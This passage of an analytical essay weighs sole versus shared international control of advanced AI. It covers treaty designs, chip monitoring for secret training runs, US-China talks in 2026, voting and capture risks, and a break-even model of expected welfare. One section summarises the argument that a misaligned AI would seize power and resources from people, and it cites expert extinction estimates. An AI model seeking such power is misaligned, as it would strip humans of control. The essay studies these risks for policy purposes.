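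However, ownership would follow wealth, so the poorest people would own almost nothing. The shares would also be worth only what the host government allowed. *AGI and World Government* expects a government to step in once a company becomes extremely powerful. Officials who had taken over its computers would not have to listen to foreign shareholders, so Open Global Investment spreads control of AI less reliably than it spreads the profits.

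Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The restrictions would end only under conditions such as a long record of success in alignment research and a globally monitored AI project.

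| | Intelsat design | Open Global Investment | Halt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nine founders, with an American majority | Company boards and shareholders, under the host state's law | The United States and China |
| Who benefits | Members most, others through profit shares and access | Shareholders and the host state | Everyone, if the danger is real, but all give up more capable AI |
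| How cheating comes to light | Oversight of large training runs | Company audits and national regulators | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and spying |

MacAskill's Intelsat design gives China no obvious reason to stop competing, since China would be a minor investor in an American-led monopoly. If China stayed out, the project would end racing among the allies, but the more dangerous race with China would continue, and China might try harder. The halt agreement includes the two states that matter most, but gives every other country less formal influence than the Intelsat design would. A project with the United States and China as equal partners would address the race more directly than either of these, but it is also the hardest of the three to imagine them accepting.

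### Finding a secret project

Any arrangement that forbids outside projects must be able to find them. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit a thousand times lower than MacAskill's, and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal under this ban. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

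Inspectors would first locate the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence agencies. Tracking only new chips would be easier, but the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding old ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At these sites, inspectors would at first need constant physical access to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

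A rough calculation shows why the limit is 16 chips. At half their top speed, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would take two years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would be as powerful as a run of 10²⁴ is now, and the same 16 chips could complete it in about a week.

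Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well. Perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for new methods in permitted training runs. They call such restrictions regrettable and usually a bad idea. Restricting research is also the least convincing part of the plan, because ideas can't be traced through electricity use or sales records, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

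Better detection would not stop a state that openly broke the agreement. The draft treaty provides for sanctions first and then, if necessary, action to disrupt the offender's project. A joint project would need similar powers against outsiders. Unlike a halt, however, it would let its members watch the most advanced work from inside, so their inspectors would know what a dangerous project looks like.

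### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has offered to share control of it. Trump and Xi discussed regulating AI at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration.

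Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both steps too. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

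Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no such agreement, but reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Trump also warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

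American chip policy moved in the other direction that week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting computing power abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced chips now need a licence if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned users.

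On 30 November the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles for supervising AI would leave each country's projects separate.

| Step in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments announced them |
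| US–China military memorandum on crisis communication | Both militaries agreed in September to conclude one as soon as possible |
| Human involvement in major military operations | An American official described a spoken understanding |
| US rule on chips and remote access | Legally in force |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal |

Only the chip rule is clearly legally binding, and it is a unilateral measure against one of the two states a full joint project would need. The dialogue and the incident channel are mainly useful as a start. Scher and colleagues expect that any halt would have to begin with small steps to build confidence and transparency, and a channel for reporting accidents is one such step. But a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions does not limit what either side builds, and it would be very hard to verify.

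The American-led version seems closer to happening, since Washington already decides which countries may buy the best chips. It could build an alliance by offering those chips to countries that obey common rules. For now, the United States makes these decisions alone and has little need to give other countries a vote. Chip controls may also make later inspections harder. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to make its own. He thinks China is many years behind, but if it succeeds, inspectors will learn much less from foreign suppliers' records about what chips it has.

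### Capture, deadlock and exit

The strongest member could take over a joint project without formally breaking any rule. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would control the budget and other routine business, and would probably supply most of the engineers and the company that employs them. After a few years, American officials might understand the AI far better than anyone else on the board. They could classify a controversial decision as routine, or secretly keep a copy of the weights. To guard against this, the allies would need their own engineers on every important team, with the right to report to their own governments.

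The treaty's temporary terms create a further danger. Members would have to replace them within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. A government that already had AGI might no longer need foreign money, talent or chip-making machines, and could refuse to give up its majority. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because the United States began with a majority of the votes and the permanent agreement of 1973 ended that majority. But satellites never gave the United States the means to do without its partners. The allies would have more bargaining power if they settled the permanent terms at the start, though nobody yet knows what good terms would be.

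Giving more members a veto makes capture harder and deadlock more likely. Suppose each of the nine founders judges a proposal correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. No major decision can pass without the United States, because the rest have only 48% of the votes. The rule about founders therefore requires the United States and at least five others to agree. Leaving aside the separate requirement for two thirds of the votes, the results are:

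| Who must agree | A good proposal passes | A bad proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 80% | 20% |
| The United States and five other founders | 75% | 0.2% |
| All nine founders | 13% | almost 0% |

On these assumptions, requiring a large majority prevents nearly all the bad decisions and blocks few of the good ones. Real allies would do less well, because they share intelligence, might all consult the same AI, and would sometimes give in to American pressure. Even so, the table is a good reason to prefer a large majority to a single decision-maker or unanimity.

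The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens by default when members cannot agree. Deploying a new model is a major decision, so a deadlock keeps the model out of use, which is usually safer. Enforcement is also a major decision, so a deadlock protects a member that is breaking the rules. A better rule might let inspectors suspend a suspicious training run immediately and require a two-thirds vote to restart it.

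Members may also leave the project. The United States could take half the computing power, the main contractor and most of the staff with it. Its allies could stop selling it chip-making equipment, but its existing chips would keep working, and a fast enough intelligence explosion might be over before the United States needed more. A smaller member would take fewer chips but also detailed knowledge of how to build the AI, which it could use itself or sell to China.

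Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with a halt. If existing chips survive, a state that abandons the agreement could move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. A joint project cannot dismantle its chips because it needs them. Kill switches are the nearest substitute, but they would have to work on American soil even if the American government opposed their use.

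## How does the answer change with the assumed probabilities?

Expected welfare is survival times quality, *S* × *Q*, so comparing two arrangements requires estimates of both for each. People are least likely to agree on *b*, the probability that a sole controller would govern for the good of everyone. Without assuming a value for *b*, one can calculate the break-even benevolence, the value above which sole control scores better.

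### Finding the break-even point

Sole control scores its own *S* times *b* + (1 − *b*)*v*, which is the same as *v* + *b*(1 − *v*). Shared control scores its own *S* times its own *Q*. At the break-even point the two scores are equal, and dividing both by the *S* of sole control leaves

**v + b(1 − v) = (S of shared ÷ S of sole) × Q of shared**

Solving for *b* gives the break-even benevolence, b\*:

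**b\* = ((S of shared ÷ S of sole) × Q of shared − v) ÷ (1 − v)**

Sole control is better than shared control if *b* is above this value and worse if *b* is below it. If the value is above 1, even a controller certain to be benevolent would not make up for the danger of gaining sole control. If it is below 0, sole control is better even if the controller is certain to be selfish.

All the inputs that follow are illustrative. The base case compares sole control with rival control:

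| Input | Sole control | Rival control |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure (*a*) | 10% | 20% |
| Misuse catastrophe (*m*) | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophic war (*w*) | 5% | 5% |
| Welfare under a selfish controller (*v*) | 0.1 | – |
| Quality if catastrophe is avoided (*Q*) | depends on *b* | 0.7 |

The chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.838 under sole control and 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.722 under rival control. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.86, so the break-even benevolence is (0.7 × 0.86 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.56.

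Splitting *b* into a state's accountability and its treatment of foreigners, also with illustrative inputs, gave a *b* of 0.55 for an American controller and 0.45 for the average winner. With these values, an American monopoly scores 0.499 and rivalry scores 0.505, which are nearly the same. A bid for sole control that China might win scores only 0.423.

### One assumption at a time

The next table changes one assumption in each row and keeps the rest of the base case.

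| Change | S of sole | S of shared | Ratio | Break-even benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 0.838 | 0.722 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Alignment failure 1% (sole) against 2% (rival) | 0.922 | 0.884 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Alignment failure 90% against 95% | 0.093 | 0.045 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| War risk of 30% on the way to sole control | 0.617 | 0.722 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Tyranny worse than extinction (*v* = −0.5) | 0.838 | 0.722 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
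| Joint project as safe as sole control | 0.838 | 0.838 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| *Q* of shared control 0.5 | 0.838 | 0.722 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| *Q* of shared control 0.9 | 0.838 | 0.722 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

In the two rows on alignment failure, rivalry strengthens the case for sole control more when it raises the risk from 90% to 95% than when it doubles the risk from 1% to 2%. The first change halves the chance of avoiding an alignment failure, from 10% to 5%, while the second lowers it only from 99% to 98%. Someone who expects AI to be very hard to control, and who thinks rivalry makes it a little harder still, should therefore accept sole control by a state with only a 27% chance of being benevolent.

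A high risk of war in the attempt to gain sole control has the opposite effect. If that risk is 30%, sole control is no longer safer than shared control, even though its risks of misalignment and misuse are lower. Above a war risk of about 43%, break-even benevolence exceeds 1, so even a perfectly benevolent state could not make sole control the better option.

The tyranny row holds the quality of shared control at 0.7, which is reasonable if rival states would limit the damage a tyrant could do. If they would not, shared control gets worse too. A *Q* of 0.7 with *v* at 0.1 corresponds to a two-thirds chance of benevolent conduct. If that chance stays the same and *v* falls to −0.5 for both arrangements, the *Q* of shared control drops to 0.5, and break-even benevolence is 0.62 instead of 0.74.

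Raising *v* also affects both arrangements, because prosperity that is easy to provide would help people under shared control too. If a selfish ruler would let prosperity spread, so that *v* is 0.6, applying the same *v* to shared control raises its *Q* to 0.87 and puts break-even benevolence at 0.37. Holding the *Q* of shared control at 0.7 would instead lower break-even benevolence to 0.01, making sole control appear better almost regardless of who held it.

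If a joint project were as safe as sole control, sole control would have no survival advantage. The comparison would then depend only on how good the outcome is if disaster is avoided, and sole control would need a *b* of at least 0.67. This calculation doesn't address whether states could build such a project. If the joint project were only as good as rivalry at avoiding disaster, the threshold would return to 0.56.

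The *Q* of shared control may be the input most worth debating, because each 0.1 added to it raises the break-even point by almost 0.1 and there is very little evidence about its value.

### Risks that both arrangements share

The formula uses only the ratio of the two chances of survival, so a risk that is equally large under both arrangements cancels out. In the base case, for example, war has a 5% probability under both arrangements, and raising both figures to 50% would leave the break-even point at 0.56.

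The risk of alignment failure probably has a part that is common to both arrangements and a part that rivalry adds. The chance of avoiding it under rivalry is then

**(1 − common risk) × (1 − added risk)**

In the base case, the common risk is 10% and rivalry adds a risk of about 11%, so the chance of avoiding both is about 0.8 (0.9 × 0.89). In the pessimistic row, sole control does better because rivalry adds 50%, not because the common risk is 90%. If rivalry added nothing, the break-even point would be 0.64 whether the common risk was 1% or 95%.

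Much of the debate over AI risk is about the part of the risk common to both cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the usual argument that a misaligned AI would be dangerous because power and resources help with almost any goal, which gives a capable system reason to take them from people. They consider the objection that a moderate amount of power would often serve an AI just as well as an extreme amount. They reply that many goals have no natural stopping point, and that a sufficiently superior system would lose little by taking control. The argument matters a great deal for how much people should fear AI, but it does little to settle which government should be in charge, unless haste or secrecy changes how often developers produce such a system.

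Reducing a risk that both arrangements share can raise welfare more than choosing the better arrangement, even if that risk cancels out of the comparison. In the base case, with *b* at 0.55, the two arrangements differ by less than 0.01. Halving the risk of alignment failure under both would raise the score of rival control by 0.06, about nine times that difference. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that a benevolent planner with fairly low aversion to risk would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

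When the common risk is very high, a halt can score much higher than either arrangement. If alignment failure is 90% likely under sole control, a perfectly benevolent monopolist scores 0.093. A halt that reduced the risk to 50% and left the other inputs as they are under rival control would score 0.316.

### What experts estimate

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich is among the critics of the survey's framing (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

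Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement should not count as independent evidence. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents a newer survey that distinguishes between slow and rapid AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was asked whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

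Individual estimates vary even more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made headlines in September 2026 with an estimate above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

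| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Panel of experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow | Median 2% |
| Panel of experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Irving | Extinction, no date given | About 50% |
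| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

These people's estimates cover different outcomes. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not count as extinction, and an AI that took permanent control without killing anyone would not count under the panel's question. Sources can also disagree about one person's estimate. Axios gives Geoffrey Hinton's as 10–20%, while Amadori and colleagues reproduce a figure of 50%. Axios also notes that researchers may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty.

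Most of the estimates also include the possibility that transformative AI never arrives, whereas the inputs *a*, *m* and *w* are conditional on its arrival. If someone gives a 5% chance to extinction from AI and a 50% chance to transformative AI arriving, their estimate of the extinction risk given its arrival is 10%.

Hardly anyone says how the risk depends on who controls the AI. Survey respondents usually give a total risk, averaging over their own guesses about governments, companies and treaties. Williams's estimate is a rare exception, but the formula would also need Williams's estimate for a world with regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Such estimates are hard to check, because the world will follow only one path and nobody can observe the outcome of the other.

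An estimate of the total risk of doom is hard to break down into its parts. Growiec and Prettner divide this risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over decisions from people, that its goals are misaligned, and that people cannot correct it if its goals go wrong later. Setting all four at 50% gives a total risk of 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, the total can be 20%. A change in who controls AI would affect the risk quite differently in these two cases. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities.

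The panel's slow and rapid scenarios are perhaps the nearest substitute, since rivalry is one reason for speed. If rivalry explained the whole difference between a 2% and a 10% risk, the ratio of survival probabilities would be 0.92 and the break-even point 0.60. That almost certainly overstates rivalry's effect, because AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario but matches or surpasses the best humans in the rapid one. But the panel's question leaves out catastrophes in which people lose control but stay alive.

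The panel's median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. This is relevant to *b*, although the question was not about a government with sole control of AI, which might be far more tempted to become authoritarian.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds. Competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power were both among the five most severe. Rivalry raises the first risk and sole control raises the second, but the ratings do not measure the trade-off between them, so a ranking of risks cannot settle the choice between sole and shared control. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the experts' probabilities assume "business as usual", under which organisations and governments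 take no new measures against AI risks.

The right way to combine different sets of probabilities is to average each arrangement's expected welfare across them and then compare the arrangements. Averaging the break-even points gives the wrong result. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two rows of the table, one in which alignment failure is 1% against 2% and one in which it is 90% against 95%. Averaging expected welfare puts the break-even point at 0.60, while averaging the rows' break-even points, 0.64 and 0.27, gives 0.45. The correct figure is close to the optimistic row's because in the pessimistic row nearly everything is lost under either arrangement, so the choice between them affects expected welfare much less.

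### When one input changes another

The calculations so far treat a state's competence and its kindness as unrelated, but more competent states may well also be kinder. For example, a government that ignores warnings from its own scientists might also ignore the interests of foreigners.

Suppose two kinds of state are equally likely to gain sole control. A careful one has a 2% risk of alignment failure and a 0.9 chance of benevolent conduct (*b*), and a reckless one has an 18% risk and a *b* of 0.2. The averages are 10% and 0.55, the same as for the American controller in the base case. But the careful state is more likely to avoid catastrophe, so among worlds that avoid it the chance of benevolent conduct is 0.58. This raises expected welfare under sole control from 0.499, which is below rivalry's 0.505, to 0.522, which is above it.

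A race may favour the reckless state, which weakens the case for sole control. In most of the race models, a state can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. If the reckless state has a 60% chance of winning, sole control scores only 0.460. A bid for sole control is worthwhile only if the careful state has at least a 47% chance of winning.

Successful alignment can lower *b* under sole control, because it also gives a would-be tyrant a dependable tool. In the base case, cutting the sole controller's risk of alignment failure from 10% to 2% raises expected welfare only if *b* stays above about 0.50. If obedient AI makes coups so much easier that *b* falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the safer technology lowers expected welfare.

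Shared control has this problem too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that when several people have access to such a system, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. The effect on *Q* then depends on whether the others' AI is good enough to stop the attempt. An analyst who lowers *a* for both arrangements should at least check whether *Q* should still have the same value in each.

### How much does risk aversion matter?

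Some people would accept a lower average outcome in exchange for less risk. Growiec and Prettner measure this with a standard formula from economics, in which the welfare from consumption *C* is

**u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)**

or the logarithm of *C* when θ is 1. Consumption is in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and death counts as zero. A higher θ means more aversion to risk, because each extra unit of consumption adds less.

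Their planner chooses between an ordinary economy that grows at 1.75% a year and an AI-run economy that grows at 30% but carries some risk that a misaligned AI kills everybody at once. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2.

The drop is so steep because welfare has a ceiling when θ is above 1. At θ = 1.5, the ordinary economy already provides 99.7% of the welfare that the AI economy would, so there is almost nothing to gain by risking extinction. Growiec and Prettner think values above 1 are more realistic, citing studies of individual behavior, but they warn that a number inferred from people's spending may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

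Choosing between sole and shared control is a different problem, since transformative AI arrives in both cases. A small example applies their formula to this choice. In this example, people have 10 times subsistence income under a selfish sole controller (roughly today's average), 100 times under shared control, and 1,000 times under a benevolent sole controller. The values of *v* and *Q* for these incomes depend on θ. The last three columns give the break-even benevolence for three of the survival ratios used above.

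| θ | v | Q of shared | Rivalry, base case | Rivalry, 30% war risk for sole control | Joint project, equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.32 | above 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | below 0 | above 1 | 0.91 |

Risk aversion favours different arrangements under different assumptions. As θ rises, wealth adds less to the value of survival, so the safer arrangement is better. That is sole control in the base case, but rivalry if gaining sole control is dangerous enough. When sole control and a joint project are equally safe, risk aversion favours the joint project because its result is steady, whereas a sole controller might turn out to be selfish.

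The example counts only income, so its formula cannot account for a ruler cruel enough to make people's lives worse than death. Readers can give such outcomes more weight by lowering *v*. Counting the tyranny in the earlier table as twice as bad, by changing *v* from −0.5 to −1, raises break-even benevolence from 0.74 to 0.80 if shared control keeps its *Q* of 0.7.

Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies have unusually little aversion to existential risk, and that competition may make them feel forced to gamble. They may therefore be much less cautious than the other people who bear the risk. Under sole control, one such leader could set *a* for the whole world. Under rivalry, the government most willing to take risks may determine how fast the others move, while a joint project that requires broad agreement gives the more cautious members a say.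 So a leader's attitude to risk can change both the probabilities and how people ought to weigh them.

### How far can such rough numbers guide a choice?

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, since people who favour an arrangement tend to be optimistic about it in several ways. A supporter of sole control might put the rivals' risk of alignment failure at 30% and their risk of war at 10%, with a *Q* of 0.6 for shared control and a *v* of 0.3. Break-even benevolence is then 0.18. A supporter of shared control might put the risk of alignment failure at 15% under both arrangements and the risk of war at 15% for sole control and 5% for rivalry, with a *Q* of 0.8 and a *v* of 0. Break-even benevolence is then 0.87. None of these numbers is absurd, and existing data cannot rule out either set.

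The comparison also depends on what happens if a bid for sole control fails. If failure returned the world to the rivalry of the base case, a failed bid would leave expected welfare unchanged, so the chance of success would not affect the break-even point. But the attempt might worsen the rivalry, lowering its score from 0.505 to 0.40. With a 50% chance of success, the state making the bid would then need a *b* of 0.70 to break even, instead of 0.56.

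Comparing sole control with the wrong alternative can change the answer more than any error in the inputs. Gan's race model implied a risk of about 29% for a monopoly won by racing and 75% for a full race. Using these figures for sole control and rivalry, with the rest of the base case unchanged, gives a break-even benevolence of 0.15. The break-even rises to 0.92 when the same monopoly is compared with a joint project that achieves the 6% risk of a common rule and is otherwise as safe as sole control. The same model can therefore support either sole or shared control, depending on whether a common rule is a realistic option.

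Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers do not yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of AI that improves itself. A probability of 10% for such an event therefore expresses a judgement, and the second decimal place of any break-even figure is not meaningful.

Rough inputs are better for testing arguments than for reaching a verdict. Someone who wants one state to win because AI is terribly dangerous has to show that rivalry makes it more dangerous, since danger that is the same in both cases cancels out of the comparison. Someone who opposes sole control because power corrupts has to say how much extra risk of extinction they would accept to avoid it. With *b* at 0.45, the average over possible winners, sole control scores better only if rivalry raises the risk of alignment failure above about 33%, compared with 10% under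 sole control. With *b* at 0.55, the threshold falls to about 21%.
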